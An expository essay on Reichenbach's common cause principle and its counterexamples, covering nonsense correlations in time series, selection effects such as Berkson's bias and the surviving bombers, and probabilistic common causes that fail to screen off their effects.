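Sober grants that one attempt to save the principle suggests a weaker version that the sea and the bread do not refute. He rejects this version too, using an argument from evolutionary biology. Biologists call a resemblance between two species a homology if both inherited it from a common ancestor, and a homoplasy if it evolved separately in each. The wings of robins and sparrows are a homology, while those of robins and bats are a homoplasy. Sober imagines animals from two species whose resemblance is a homoplasy,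 and whose heights rise together over their lifetimes. The heights are associated, but no common ancestor explains the association. A defender of the principle could answer that similar environments favoured similar growth in both lineages. This answer is weak because two similar environments are two causes, not a single cause like the meal shared by the actors in the theatre troupe.

Sober keeps the Likelihood Principle, under which an observation favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. In the troupe example, a double illness has probability 0.64 if the food was tainted and 0.01 if it was not, so it favours tainted food by 64 to 1. If the sea and the price of bread were each going to rise anyway, it was almost certain that both would rise, with or without a common cause. The ratio is then close to 1, and the observation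 favours neither hypothesis. The rule gives a sensible result in both cases, but applying it requires some prior idea of how each quantity behaves on its own.

### Nonsense correlations

Yule (1926) met the same puzzle in social statistics. *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* compares the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation coefficient was 0.9512. For 46 independent pairs drawn from an uncorrelated population, the coefficient varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√46, or about 0.147. The observed coefficient is 6.45 times as large, so by the usual test the odds against getting it by chance are many millions to one.

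Yule imagined an enthusiast who would credit the progress of science with both declines. He thought this explanation was absurd, and that the two quantities had no causal connection, even an indirect one. He was also dissatisfied with the standard remark that such correlations reflect the influence of time, because he could not regard time itself as a cause.

The usual test goes wrong because it assumes that each observation is independent of the one before. Successive values of a time series, a quantity recorded at regular intervals, are rarely independent. If the death rate is above average this year, it will probably be above average next year, so 46 years of records contain far less information than 46 independent draws. Yule illustrated the problem with two waves of equal period, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Over a whole cycle their correlation is exactly zero. Over a short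 stretch each wave is nearly a straight line, so the correlation is close to 1 if both slope the same way and close to −1 if they do not. An observer whose records cover a tenth of a cycle will usually find a very strong correlation and hardly ever one near zero.

He then made artificial series by drawing cards, counting black as positive and red as negative, and reshuffling after every draw so that the draws were independent. Adding up such draws gives a random walk, in which each value is the previous value plus a random change. The 600 correlation coefficients he computed between unrelated samples of ten draws had a standard deviation of 0.32, the value expected in theory. For random walks, which he made by drawing numbered counters from a bag, the standard deviation was 0.51. He also built smoother series in which the changes were correlated, so that a rise tended to follow a rise. More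 than a third of the coefficients between these were above 0.9 or below −0.9. Yule kept the word "nonsense" for the smooth series, and said that random walks gave widely scattered results without a definite tendency to mislead.

Yule left the mathematics to others, and the proof came 91 years later, in 2017. In *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!*, Ernst, Shepp and Wyner calculated the variance of the correlation coefficient for two independent Wiener processes. A Wiener process is the continuous curve that a random walk approaches as its steps become smaller and more numerous. The coefficient is the covariance of the two curves divided by the square root of the product of their variances, and such a ratio is hard to average directly. They therefore started with a generating function, a single formula that encodes the joint behaviour of the covariance and the two variances. They found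 it in closed form and used it to express the average of the squared coefficient as a double integral that a computer can evaluate. The average coefficient is zero by symmetry, so this integral equals the variance, which is about 0.2405, and the standard deviation is about 0.49.

A longer record does not narrow the spread of correlation coefficients between independent random walks. A random walk of 10,000 steps, once rescaled, looks like one of 100 steps, and a correlation coefficient ignores scale. With 10,000 independent pairs of observations, the coefficient would have a standard deviation of 0.01. For pairs of independent random walks of 10,000 steps, Ernst and colleagues found by simulation that the middle 95% of coefficients ran from −0.83 to 0.83. Longer records also make the usual significance tests worse, because the test statistics grow without limit as the series lengthen.

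Yule thought the correlation between his marriages and deaths was a fluke that a much longer record would remove. That is true of his waves, which eventually complete their cycle, but not of random walks or Sober's example. If two quantities each tend to rise, the accumulated rise eventually dwarfs the fluctuations, and the correlation coefficient approaches 1 as the record grows. Sober was therefore right that an unrepresentative sample does not explain the correlation between sea levels and bread prices.

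### Whether the frequencies are probabilities

The economist Kevin Hoover replied to Sober in 2003 that the example contains a sample association but no correlation. As San Pedro summarises the reply, only a correlation, which belongs to the probability model and not to the sample, can reveal something real about the system. Sober read the three probabilities of 1/2 off the table as frequencies, and nothing in the table shows that they come from a single probability distribution, which the definition of correlation requires. Hoover objects that the data are non-stationary, meaning that features such as their average change over time. Ordinary measures of association do not generally reflect probabilistic dependence in such data.

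The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with an urn. Someone can estimate the share of black balls in an urn from the share they draw, as long as each draw is independent of the others. Sea levels at Venice in successive years are not independent, because a high sea one year makes a high sea the next year likely. But the entry notes that the illnesses in the theatre troupe form a time series too. A leading man who is ill tonight is more likely to be ill tomorrow, and once he has recovered he may be immune for a while. If dependence between successive observations excludes the sea and the bread, it seems to exclude Reichenbach's favourite example as well.

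This difficulty is a reason to drop the demand for independent draws, but not Hoover's demand for stationarity. Suppose each actor's health on one night has a correlation of ρ with the same actor's health on the next, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further night. If the two actors' illnesses are unrelated, n nights are worth about n(1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²) independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, a thousand nights count as 600, and the stage manager can still learn from them. With ρ at 0.99 they count as ten, and with ρ at 1 they count as none. The last case is the random walk, where the scatter in the measured correlation doesn't shrink as the record gets longer. The actors recover, so their illness rates settle down over the years, but sea levels and bread prices have no fixed level to return to. In practice, a short record with ρ at 0.99 is hard to tell from a random walk.

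Sober could insist that the table does define probabilities. Suppose someone writes the eight years on slips of paper, draws one at random and looks up that year's sea level and bread price. The three probabilities are then exactly 1/2 and the correlation is genuine. But the draw determines both readings, so anyone who knows which year was drawn learns nothing about one reading from the other. The draw is a common cause that screens them off from each other. Suppose instead that history could run many times, with sea level and bread price each following its own causes. Among all the versions of year 7, a sea level higher than usual for that year would be no more common when bread was more expensive than usual for that year, so there would be no correlation to explain.

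The counterexample seems to need a different reading of probability, as frequency in the one actual history. Reichenbach himself held a frequency theory, so a defender of his principle has some reason to take this reading seriously. But he meant frequencies in the long run. If both quantities keep rising without limit, the share of years in which each exceeds any fixed mark approaches 1, and so does the share in which both do. Since the product of 1 and 1 is 1, the correlation disappears. It remains only if frequencies in a limited stretch of history count as probabilities, and a defender of the principle has good reason to reject that.

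### The mixing theorem

Daniel Steel, who also replied in 2003, accepted the point that Hoover denied. San Pedro reports that Steel explained the correlation with the mixing theorem, which gives the conditions under which a mixture of two populations shows a dependence that neither population has on its own. If A and B are independent within each population, the size of this dependence is given by the formula for a common cause, c(1 − c)(a₁ − a₀)(b₁ − b₀), with membership of one population in place of the cause and c as that population's share of the cases. The dependence disappears only if A or B is equally probable in both populations. In Sober's table the populations are the later and the earlier four years. A and B are certain in the later years and impossible in the earlier ones, so the formula gives ½ × ½ × 1 × 1 = 1/4, which is the difference between P(A and B) = 1/2 and P(A)P(B) =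 1/4.

Steel built a model of this kind from sea levels and bread prices in two distant periods. San Pedro points out that the theorem implies a dependence even if the two series come from completely different periods of history, such as eighteenth-century bread prices and twentieth-century sea levels. Steel concluded that Sober's counterexample is genuine, because the correlation is real and no common cause explains it, and that the principle does not apply to non-stationary series.

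San Pedro agrees with Steel that the correlation may be genuine, but asks whether it has no common cause. Gábor Hofer-Szabó and colleagues proved that one can always extend the description of a situation to include an event that screens off a given correlation. In the table, "the year is later than average" is such an event. Given this event, a high sea level and expensive bread both have probability 1, and without it both have probability 0, so all four of Reichenbach's conditions hold. San Pedro admits that he cannot see how the lateness of a year could cause anything. He hopes that some other event one could add will make sense as a cause, but he does not name one.

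The later-than-average event screens off the yes-or-no events from each other, but the sea levels and bread prices themselves remain associated within each half of the table, with coefficients of 0.93 in years 1 to 4 and 0.96 in years 5 to 8. Only holding the exact year fixed would remove that association, and each year has just one sea level and one bread price, so there would be no association left to measure.

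Arntzenius (1993), in *The Common Cause Principle*, suggests a more natural way to screen off the correlation, which is to condition on both the sea level and the bread price at some earlier moment. Given both, the sea level and the bread price at any later moment are plausibly independent of each other. The earlier pair would not count as a common cause, since the old bread price has no effect on the sea. But Sober's example could be consistent with a version of the principle that requires only an earlier event that screens off the correlation.

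San Pedro also suggests that the correlation needs no causal explanation. Reichenbach introduced his principle to account for improbable coincidences, and two rising quantities are likely to be high in the same years. San Pedro calls such correlations purely formal, and says that whether Sober's example refutes the principle depends on whether purely formal correlations need a causal explanation. This restriction is reasonable, but an investigator has to know that a correlation is purely formal before setting it aside.

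Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, finds problems with attempts to show that the example does not conflict with the principle, or that the conflict has no practical consequences. He offers a version of the principle that avoids the known counterexamples and is explicitly a fallible epistemic rule. Under such a rule, a correlation is a reason to suspect a causal link, but other information, such as both series having a trend, can override that reason. Sober's example therefore cannot refute the rule. However, the rule no longer implies Reichenbach's original claim that there is a cause behind every correlation.

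### Differencing and cointegration

Economists often have to analyze trending data before this dispute is settled. Their simplest remedy is differencing, which replaces each value with the change since the previous one. This turns a steady trend into a constant, which has no effect on a correlation coefficient, and a random walk into its separate steps. Ernst and colleagues note that the coefficient between the steps of two independent random walks tends to zero as the record grows, so longer records help again. If the changes in two series are still correlated over a long record, their steady trends cannot be the reason, and it makes sense to look for a causal link. Differencing lowers the coefficient in Sober's table from 0.990 to 0.471, but eight years of data are too few to support any further conclusion.

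A comparison made at one time avoids the problem of shared trends. Lung cancer deaths and cigarette smoking both rose in the first half of the twentieth century, but that association alone would be little better evidence of causation than Sober's. Doll and Hill compared patients from the same years with one another, so no trend over time could have produced their result.

Differencing also discards information. Suppose the price of wheat in a region follows a random walk whose weekly steps have variance 1, and the price in each of two towns is the regional price plus a local deviation with variance 4, drawn anew each week. The weekly change in each town then has variance 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, but the two towns' changes share only the regional step, with variance 1, so their correlation is 1/9, or about 0.11, which is easy to overlook. Yet the two prices stay close together over time. After 10,000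 weeks the regional price will typically have moved by about 100 units, while the gap between the towns will still be only about 3.

Engle and Granger (1987), in *Co-integration and Error Correction*, developed methods for relationships of this kind. Two series are cointegrated if each becomes stationary only after differencing, but some weighted combination of them is stationary without it. The wheat prices are cointegrated because subtracting one from the other removes the regional random walk, whereas no weighted combination of two independent random walks is stationary. Cointegration between random walks is therefore good evidence of a causal link, but it does not identify which kind. One town's price might follow the other's, or both might follow the region's, and choosing between these explanations requires outside knowledge, as it did for smoking and lung cancer.

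If two quantities each rise at their own constant rate, subtracting the right multiple of one from the other cancels both trends exactly, even if the quantities are unrelated. In Sober's table, the bread price minus 1.82 times the sea level stays within 1.2 units of its average, although the bread price rises by 16. Someone who looked only for a stable combination would conclude that sea level and bread prices are related. A sound test allows each series its own straight-line trend and checks whether the movements around those trends are related.

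### The Moon and the Andromeda galaxy

An online exchange in 2026 gave a cleaner example than the sea and the bread. The Moon moves away from the Earth by about 3.8 centimetres a year, because the tides it raises push it outwards. The Andromeda galaxy approaches the Milky Way at about 110 kilometres a second, because gravity pulls the two galaxies together. The correlation between the Moon's yearly average distance and Andromeda's distance has been very close to −1 for as long as there have been people.

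Hoover would call the correlation between the Moon's growing distance and Andromeda's shrinking distance a sample association between two non-stationary series, and San Pedro would call it purely formal. Both verdicts seem right. Differencing also works, since the yearly changes are practically constant and leave nothing to correlate. A careless search for a stable combination fails completely, because Andromeda comes about 900 million kilometres closer for every centimetre the Moon gains, and a combination with that weight stays flat for centuries. Arntzenius's way of screening off succeeds trivially, because today's distances and speeds practically fix the later distances, and two events that are both certain are always independent. Naming the Big Bang as the common cause doesn't explain why this pair is correlated, because the Big Bang lies behind every pair of events, including the uncorrelated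 ones.

Two planets that circle different stars with exactly the same period are a harder case for these replies. Neither planet's position has a trend, but if the planets move in step, their positions stay perfectly correlated for as long as they orbit. Differencing doesn't remove the correlation, because the daily or yearly changes follow the same cycle as the positions. Observing thousands of orbits adds no information either, since each orbit repeats the one before and the only chance event was where each planet started. If history were rerun with random starting points, the planets would usually be out of step, by a different amount each time. The record of a single history shows only one of those amounts, so an astronomer who wants to know whether the planets are linked has to ask how the two systems formed.

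## Hospital patients and returning bombers: correlation made by selection

Two causally unrelated things can be correlated because of how cases get into a data set. Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician at the Mayo Clinic, noticed this problem in hospital records. A laboratory investigator divides healthy animals into two groups, treats one, and counts how many in each fall ill. A hospital statistician starts with patients who are already ill and sorts them by whether they have disease A and whether they have disease B. Both studies produce a table of four numbers, but Berkson (1946) argued in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* that the hospital table may need a different interpretation, because the diseases are part of the reason these people are patients.

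### Two unrelated diseases in one hospital

Suppose diseases A and B occur independently, each with probability 0.1, and a hospital admits exactly those people who have at least one of them. Out of 1,000 people, 10 have both diseases, 90 have only A, 90 have only B and 810 have neither, so the hospital has 190 patients. Among them, the probability of having A is 100/190, or 0.526, and the probability of having B is the same. The probability of having both is 10/190, or 0.053, whereas it would be 0.526 × 0.526, or 0.277, if the diseases were independent among the patients.

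A patient without A must have B, since she would not otherwise be in the hospital. A patient with A has B with probability 0.1, like anyone else in the town. A doctor who saw only hospital patients would think that each disease protects against the other.

Real hospitals are less strict, but the arithmetic carries over. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of having B among people with and without A, is 1 if the diseases are independent. Admission multiplies each of the four numbers in the table by the share of that group who go to hospital, so

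odds ratio in hospital = odds ratio in the population × (s₂ × s₀) / (sₐ × s_b)

where s₂ is the admission rate of people with both diseases, s₀ of people with neither, and sₐ and s_b of people with only A or only B. The last factor is 1 only if A multiplies the chance of admission by the same amount in people with B as in people without it.

The factor would equal exactly 1 only by coincidence. Suppose each disease leads to admission in 10% of cases and all other causes together do so in 2%, independently. Someone with one disease then has a 0.118 probability of admission, and someone with both has a 0.206 probability. The factor is 0.206 × 0.02 / 0.118², or about 0.30. Independent routes into hospital always give a factor below 1. But *An analysis of Berkson's bias in case-control studies* points out that doctors' decisions about patients with two conditions can matter more than the independent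 rates Berkson assumed. If doctors are especially quick to admit patients with both diseases, s₂ is large and the diseases can look positively correlated.

Death can select cases in the same way. *Observations by a statistical watchdog* reports that in the 1950s a well-known professor, Henschen, used autopsy data to argue that arteriosclerosis and cancer are negatively correlated. The physician Willem van der Linden and a statistical colleague showed with a small numerical example that different death risks could produce a negative correlation in such data even if the two diseases were unrelated among the living.

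### A test with household interviews

Researchers cited Berkson's argument for three decades without checking it against data, as Sackett (1979) remarks in *Bias in Analytic Research*. He had just helped to check it in *An empirical demonstration of Berkson's bias* (Roberts, Spitzer and colleagues, 1978), which used household interviews with random samples of the general population. The interviews covered illnesses and recent hospital stays, so Roberts and colleagues could calculate the odds ratio between two conditions both for everyone and for people who had been in hospital in the previous six months. Sackett reprints the counts for two pairs of conditions.

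| | All 2,784 people | The 257 recently in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory disease and disease of the bones and organs of movement: people with both | 17 | 5 |
| Odds ratio | 1.06 | 4.06 |
| Allergic or metabolic disease and fatigue: people with both | 13 | 1 |
| Odds ratio | 1.89 | 0.37 |

In the community, respiratory disease and bone disease were practically unrelated. Among hospital patients they were strongly associated, because 29% of the people with both had been admitted, compared with 7% to 10% of everyone else. The association between fatigue and allergic or metabolic disease changed direction among hospital patients, because only 8% of the people with both had been admitted, compared with 15% of those with only the allergic or metabolic disease and 21% of those with only fatigue.

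These ratios are based on very small numbers. If the 17 people with respiratory and bone disease were as likely to be in hospital as everyone else, the chance of finding five or more of them there would be about one in sixty. Sackett also chose these two pairs as examples from a larger set. One more patient with both fatigue and allergic or metabolic disease would have doubled the ratio of 0.37. Although the survey is good evidence that hospital figures can be badly off, it is a poor guide to how far off they usually are.

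Berkson wrote that any remedy for this problem would require "data which would themselves answer the primary question". Sackett agrees that a survey of the general population avoids the problem, but such a survey lacks the speed and low cost that make hospital studies attractive.

Doll and Hill's 1950 study of smoking took both its lung cancer patients and its comparison patients from hospitals, so Berkson's argument applies to it. By the formula, if smokers and non-smokers with lung cancer were equally likely to reach hospital, selection alone could produce the odds ratio of about 14 only if non-smokers without lung cancer were 14 times as likely to be in hospital as smokers without it. That is hard to believe, and later follow-up studies found a strong association without using hospital patients.

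### Smokers and COVID-19

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, smokers seemed to be protected from the disease. The Conversation's *Smokers were never really protected from COVID, despite what early studies claimed* (2021) traces this "smoker's paradox" to a review of hospital patients in China, followed by similar reports from Italy and France. In one French hospital study, *Lower Rate of Daily Smokers With Symptomatic COVID-19*, 4.1% of the inpatients and 6.1% of the 139 outpatients smoked daily. After adjustment for age and sex, daily smokers in both groups were about a quarter as common as in the French population.

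In April 2020, Berlin, Le Faou and Thomas reviewed the French study for a society of tobacco specialists and asked whether selection had distorted the comparison. To enter the study, a person had to catch the virus, develop symptoms, reach this hospital and test positive. Smoking, or something correlated with it such as a person's job, could affect any of these steps. Berkson's problem applies directly to studies that compare COVID-19 patients with other patients. Smoking sends people to hospital with heart and lung disease, so among patients it can be negatively correlated with COVID-19 even if it has no effect on infection.

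Researchers exposed the error by studying volunteers in UK Biobank, a British health study that had enrolled them years before the pandemic. According to the limbic, a medical news site, the analysis covered 421,469 of them from January to August 2020. Of these, 13,446 took a swab test, 1,649 tested positive, 968 went to hospital and 444 died. MDedge's *Does smoking influence COVID-19 outcomes* (2021) reports that the odds of going to hospital with COVID-19 were 1.80 times as high for current smokers as for people who had never smoked (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 2.29). People who smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day were about six times as likely to die of COVID-19 as those who had never smoked.

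The British figures do not show which step made the French study's result misleading. Selection may not be the whole explanation, since the French patients reported their own smoking habits and some may have quit when they fell ill.

### The returning bombers

A well-known picture from the Second World War shows the outline of a bomber covered in red dots, one for each hole on the planes that came back from their missions. The dots cluster in some places and are almost absent from others, so a patch's location on the plane is strongly correlated with whether it has a hole. Price (2026), in *Retrieving the Baby*, considers the three explanations that the common cause principle allows. The plane might influence the bullets, for instance with a force field that steers them to certain places on it. The bullets might influence the plane, if it dodged in a way that made them hit those places. Or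 something else might guide both, as an embroiderer moves the needle with one hand and the cloth with the other.

None of these is right, because the holes come from planes that survived, and planes hit in the other places did not return. The armour should therefore go where the returning planes have no holes. People usually credit this insight to Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, though Price notes that the story may be apocryphal.

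Suppose that enemy fire hits each patch of each plane with probability 0.1. A hit on an engine patch brings the plane down with probability 0.8, a hit on a wing patch does so with probability 0.1, and other hits can be ignored. Among the planes that return, an engine patch has a hole with probability 0.02/0.92, or about 2%, and a wing patch with probability 0.09/0.99, or about 9%. Location and damage are independent over all the planes. Whether a plane returns depends on both, so its return is a collider, and an observer on the airfield sees only the planes that returned.

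### Whether selection refutes the principle

Read literally, Reichenbach's principle fails in these cases. Among returning bombers, or among patients in Berkson's hospital, two things are correlated although neither causes the other and they have no common cause. The same is true in Papineau's example of anxiety and body weight. If the population of interest is people with the same blood pressure, the negative correlation between anxiety and weight is a fact about that population, and collecting more data from it won't make the correlation go away.

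Defenders usually reply that the principle concerns the whole population. There is no correlation to explain among all the planes that flew or all the people in the town. Papineau mentions the related reply that the correlation loses its apparent meaning once the study includes the collider as a variable.

His own account explains why selected groups should be an exception. In his system of laws, weight and anxiety each come from an error term, e_W and e_A, and blood pressure is H = aW + bA + e_H. Correlations in such a system reveal causes because the three error terms are independent. If a hospital admits only people whose blood pressure is h, their error terms must satisfy a·e_W + b·e_A + e_H = h, so a patient with a lower e_W must have a higher e_A or e_H. The error terms are therefore no longer independent among these patients, even though the laws are the same.

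If defenders of the principle may choose any population as the whole, they can explain away almost any correlation as a product of selection. Price imagines a factory that mints coins at one of two settings in each shift. One setting gives ordinary coins, and the other gives coins with two heads or two tails. Alice looks at one side of every coin and Bob looks at the other. Within a shift their records are perfectly correlated, negatively for ordinary coins and positively for the others. Over many shifts, with the settings equally common, there is no correlation. One could therefore describe the pattern within a shift as a product of selection from a larger uncorrelated group, but it also has an ordinary common cause, the process that stamped both sides. Price later restricts attention to cases where the larger group is suitably natural and a real physical process does the selecting. The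 planes that took off and the people of a town are natural groups in this sense.

He also concludes that selection can remove the need for a causal explanation without showing that there is no cause. Suppose bombers really had force fields with two settings, and planes with one setting never survived. The holes in the returning planes would then be a product of selection, even though the planes had also steered the bullets.

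### The principle restated for selected groups

Causal graphs allow a version of the principle that needs no whole population. The idea, due to Judea Pearl, is to say when a path between two variables is open. With some variables held fixed, a path is open if both of these hold:

- none of the fixed variables lies on the path, except as a collider;
- every collider on the path is fixed, or has an effect that is fixed.

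Under the restated principle, which Papineau gives in a footnote, if two variables are still correlated when certain others are fixed, some path between them is open. With nothing fixed, an open path can only run from one variable to the other or through a common cause, so the original principle is a special case. The restated principle also covers selected groups if we add a variable for whether a case gets into the data, with arrows to it from whatever affects this, and treat that variable as fixed. In Berkson's hospital the graph is A → admission ← B, and fixing admission opens the path between A and B.

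A researcher who works from a pharmacy's list of hospital prescriptions, without looking at admissions, has still selected by an effect of the collider, admission. The diseases will therefore usually be correlated on the list too.

The two variables of interest need not affect selection themselves. In Britain, until late April 2020, tests for COVID-19 went mostly to health workers and to people ill enough for hospital. Suppose that health workers smoke less than other people. Then there is a path from smoking to severe illness:

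smoking ← job → tested ← severe illness

Among people who were tested, smoking and severe illness will be correlated even if smoking has no effect on the disease. Job is on the path connecting them and is not a collider, so a researcher can close the path by holding job fixed. This remedy isn't available in Berkson's hospital, where the diseases themselves bring the patients in.

In *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins find that fixing a common effect is the source of many errors that epidemiologists had treated separately, including those that arise when people drop out of a long study. Unlike this selection bias, confounding comes from a common cause, so researchers should hold a common cause fixed but leave a common effect free to vary.

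The restated principle holds for the hospital and the bombers, but it supports a weaker inference. We can infer a cause or a common cause from a correlation only if we also know that selection did not open some other path.

### Selection without causes, and selection that hides them

Even the restated principle assumes that causes are involved somewhere, but Price gives an example in which they are not. It pairs the decimal digits of π and e, place by place, and assumes that all four combinations of odd and even are equally common. (If they are not, two other irrational numbers will do.) If we keep only the places where the two digits are not both odd, each digit is odd in a third of them. Independence would make both odd in a ninth of these places, but both are odd in none. Of the first ten decimal places, we drop only the first, with 1 in π and 7 in e. In the other nine, whenever one digit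 is odd the other is even.

This is a matter of logic, and nobody would look for a common cause of the digits. A defender of the common cause principle can fairly say that it concerns events, not numbers. But the example shows that selection can produce correlations without causation. Price wants to establish this because he argues that the correlations between entangled particles also come from selection.

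Selection can also remove a correlation. Price supposes that two rare diseases both come from defects on the Y chromosome, so only people with a Y chromosome get them. Suppose 1% of these people have each disease, independently of the other. In a population where half the people have a Y chromosome, 0.5% have each disease and 0.005% have both, twice the rate expected if the diseases were independent. In a clinic that treats only people with a Y chromosome, the correlation disappears because every patient has the common cause, which screens off one disease from the other, as Reichenbach required. A doctor who saw only this clinic's patients would miss the evidence that the diseases share a cause.

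The clinic could also treat everybody, and the correlation would disappear if a researcher later selected only the records that list a Y chromosome. Selection by a common cause can come before or after the diseases appear, but selection by a common effect normally has to come after the causes, as surviving bombers can be selected only after the enemy has fired on them.

### How the cases got into the data

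Every data set leaves something out, so the advice to study the whole population is hard to follow. Papineau's example is limited to British adults with no long-term illness. Weight and anxiety can both contribute to long-term illness, so leaving out people with such an illness could make weight and anxiety look negatively correlated before anyone has measured blood pressure. UK Biobank consists of volunteers, who tend to be better educated and less likely to smoke than the rest of the country. It avoided the early studies' fault of selecting people by whether they had COVID-19, but its members are still not a random sample of Britons.

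Some kinds of selection do not distort the odds ratio. Sackett cites a postal survey of American veterans in which 85% of non-smokers but only 67% of cigarette smokers replied within 30 days. If the chance of a reply depends on smoking and on nothing else connected with the disease under study, the admission factor in the formula above is exactly 1, and the odds ratio is correct. It is wrong if, say, sick smokers are especially unlikely to reply. Researchers cannot tell whether this is so from the replies alone, but comparing them with late replies, or with a register of the whole group, can give a hint.

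Trying to remove one kind of selection can easily introduce another. Sackett describes two studies of oestrogen treatment and cancer of the womb lining at the same institution. Among women in a tumour registry, the odds ratio was 9.8. Ralph Horwitz and Alvan Feinstein suspected that oestrogen caused bleeding, which led doctors to look for cancer and find cases they would otherwise have missed. They therefore studied women who had all had a surgical procedure that could reveal the cancer, most of them after bleeding, and the odds ratio fell to 1.7.

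Oestrogen and the cancer both cause bleeding, so bleeding is a collider. Women who bleed without taking oestrogen must be bleeding for some other reason, and cancer is one possibility. Studying mainly women who bled therefore raises the share of cancer among those not taking oestrogen, which lowers the odds ratio. The odds ratio of 9.8 may be too high because doctors searched harder for cancer in women on oestrogen, and the 1.7 may be too low because most of the women had bled. To choose between them, we would need to know how often doctors miss this cancer in women who do not bleed, and neither table includes that number.

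## The chemical factory and the broken brick: common causes that do not screen off

A defender of the common cause principle can answer the hospital and bomber examples by pointing to how the cases got into the data. This reply does not work against the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright's chemical factory, where everyone agrees on the common cause and the problem is with screening off. In *The Dappled World* (1999), she argues that causes that act probabilistically do not in general satisfy the causal Markov condition, though the condition may suit many deterministic models.

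### The cheap factory

Glymour (1999), in *Rabbit Hunting*, quotes her story at length. A city buys a chemical for its sewage plant from Clean/Green on some days and from Cheap-but-Dirty on others. Cheap-but-Dirty uses a genuinely chancy process, which yields the chemical on 80% of the days it runs. The process releases a pollutant on exactly those days. Given that it runs, the outcomes have these probabilities:

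| | In the story | If the process screened off |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and pollutant | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Chemical only | 0 | 0.16 |
| Pollutant only | 0 | 0.16 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.04 |

Reichenbach's conditions would be right if the process involved two separate chance events, one for the chemical and one for the pollutant. In Cartwright's factory, a single chance event determines whether each is produced.

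The company defends itself with the principle, arguing that if its process caused both the chemical and the pollutant, the two would be independent on the days it was the supplier. They are not, so it concludes that the pollution must come from using the chemical at the sewage plant. Glymour finds this story incoherent, because pollution from use would not depend on who supplied the chemical, and using Clean/Green's chemical causes no pollution.

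The causal Markov condition therefore doesn't clear the company. On days when the chemical arrives, the pollutant appears only if Cheap-but-Dirty supplied the chemical. Unless something else influences both the choice of supplier and the pollution, the graph needs an arrow from supplier to pollutant that bypasses the chemical. But if the city had records only from Cheap-but-Dirty, covering both running and idle days, the pollutant would appear exactly when the chemical did, which would fit the company's story.

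### Interactive forks

Wesley Salmon had already raised this kind of objection to Reichenbach. In his best-known example, a beginner at pool has an even chance of sinking the eight ball in a corner pocket, and the balls lie so that the cue ball will drop into the other corner pocket if and only if the eight ball goes in. Given the shot, each ball drops with probability 1/2, but both drop with probability 1/2 too, rather than the 1/4 that screening off would require. Salmon called this an interactive fork, because the effects come from a single interaction. He kept Reichenbach's name, conjunctive fork, for cases where the cause screens off.

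The exact direction and speed of the cue settle where both pool balls go, so a full enough description of the shot screens off one ball's path from the other's. Salmon's second example, Compton scattering, is harder to answer. An X-ray photon strikes an electron and loses some of its energy to the electron. How much depends on the angle at which the photon leaves, and standard quantum theory gives only probabilities for that angle. Someone who knows everything about the photon and the electron before the collision therefore cannot predict how they will divide the energy, but can calculate either share from the other.

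### Why conservation plus chance defeats screening off

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an everyday version in which a 2 kg brick falls on a hard, peaked surface and breaks into two pieces. Suppose where it cracks is a matter of chance. Let A be the event that one piece weighs 1.2 kg and B the event that the other weighs 0.8 kg. Since the masses must sum to 2 kg, A happens exactly when B does. If each has probability 0.05, both happen with probability 0.05, while independence would give 0.0025.

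No earlier event C can remove this correlation unless it fixes the outcome. Write q for p(A | C). Because A and B always go together, p(B | C) and p(A & B | C) also equal q. Screening off then requires

q = q × q

which is true only if q is 0 or 1. The same proof covers the factory. It also extends to all the possible masses at once. If X and Y are the masses of the two pieces and M their fixed total, then

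cov(X, Y) = cov(X, M − X) = −var(X)

Here cov is the covariance, which is zero for independent quantities, and var is the variance. Learning more about the fall may narrow the range of possible masses and so bring the covariance closer to zero, but the covariance reaches zero only when X cannot vary.

Arntzenius, in the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, states that whenever a total is conserved while its parts develop by chance, the parts are correlated and nothing earlier screens them off. His example, taken from Bas van Fraassen, is a particle that decays into two parts whose momenta must add up to the original momentum. Under conservation laws, the principle holds only if the parts develop deterministically, and then it holds trivially, because the earlier state makes everything else irrelevant.

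A real brick is a weak counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that classical physics describes no processes that are both random and governed by a conservation law. Quantum mechanics does, on interpretations in which measurement results are truly random, but entanglement complicates those cases.

### Causes described too coarsely

A common reply is that the cause in these examples needs a finer description. Suppose the theatre troupe's food is fresh, slightly off or badly off, each with probability 1/3, and that each actor falls ill with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 accordingly. At each level the two illnesses are independent, so the state of the food screens them off. But the stage manager records only "fresh" or "off", which merges the top two levels. Then, on nights when the food is off:

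- Each actor is ill with probability (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.7.
- Both are ill with probability (0.25 + 0.81)/2 = 0.53.
- Independence would give 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

Hearing that the leading man is ill gives the manager some reason to think the food was badly off, which raises the leading lady's probability of illness from 0.7 to 0.53/0.7, or about 0.76. Glymour lists merging values in this way among the easy ways to produce a sham counterexample to the Markov condition.

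The reply that Cartwright has described the process too coarsely works only if the process is deterministic. Suppose the factory's runs are of two equally common kinds, one that succeeds with probability 0.95 and one with probability 0.65. For a kind that succeeds with probability q, the gap between the joint probability and the product of the separate probabilities is q(1 − q). The average gap is then 0.1375, only slightly below the original 0.16. In general, the average gap is 0.16 minus the variance of q across the kinds of run, and it reaches zero only if every kind always succeeds or always fails.

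Gebharter and Retzlaff (2020), in *A new proposal how to handle counterexamples to Markov causation*, point out that Cartwright can stipulate that no finer description of the process exists, since the factory is fictional. A plant engineer whose process failed one day in five would still look for one, and would probably find it in the temperature or the purity of the ingredients.

### "Nowhere"

Glymour asks where this factory is and answers "nowhere". He regards the Markov condition as a hypothesis about nature, which an imaginary case cannot refute, just as imagining an object that accelerates past the speed of light does not refute special relativity. He challenges the reader to use hammer and nails, light bulbs and batteries, or household chemicals to build a system without feedback that violates the condition even when all the causes are taken into account. He allows that there may be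 rare exceptions, but thinks it would be a bad strategy to rely on them.

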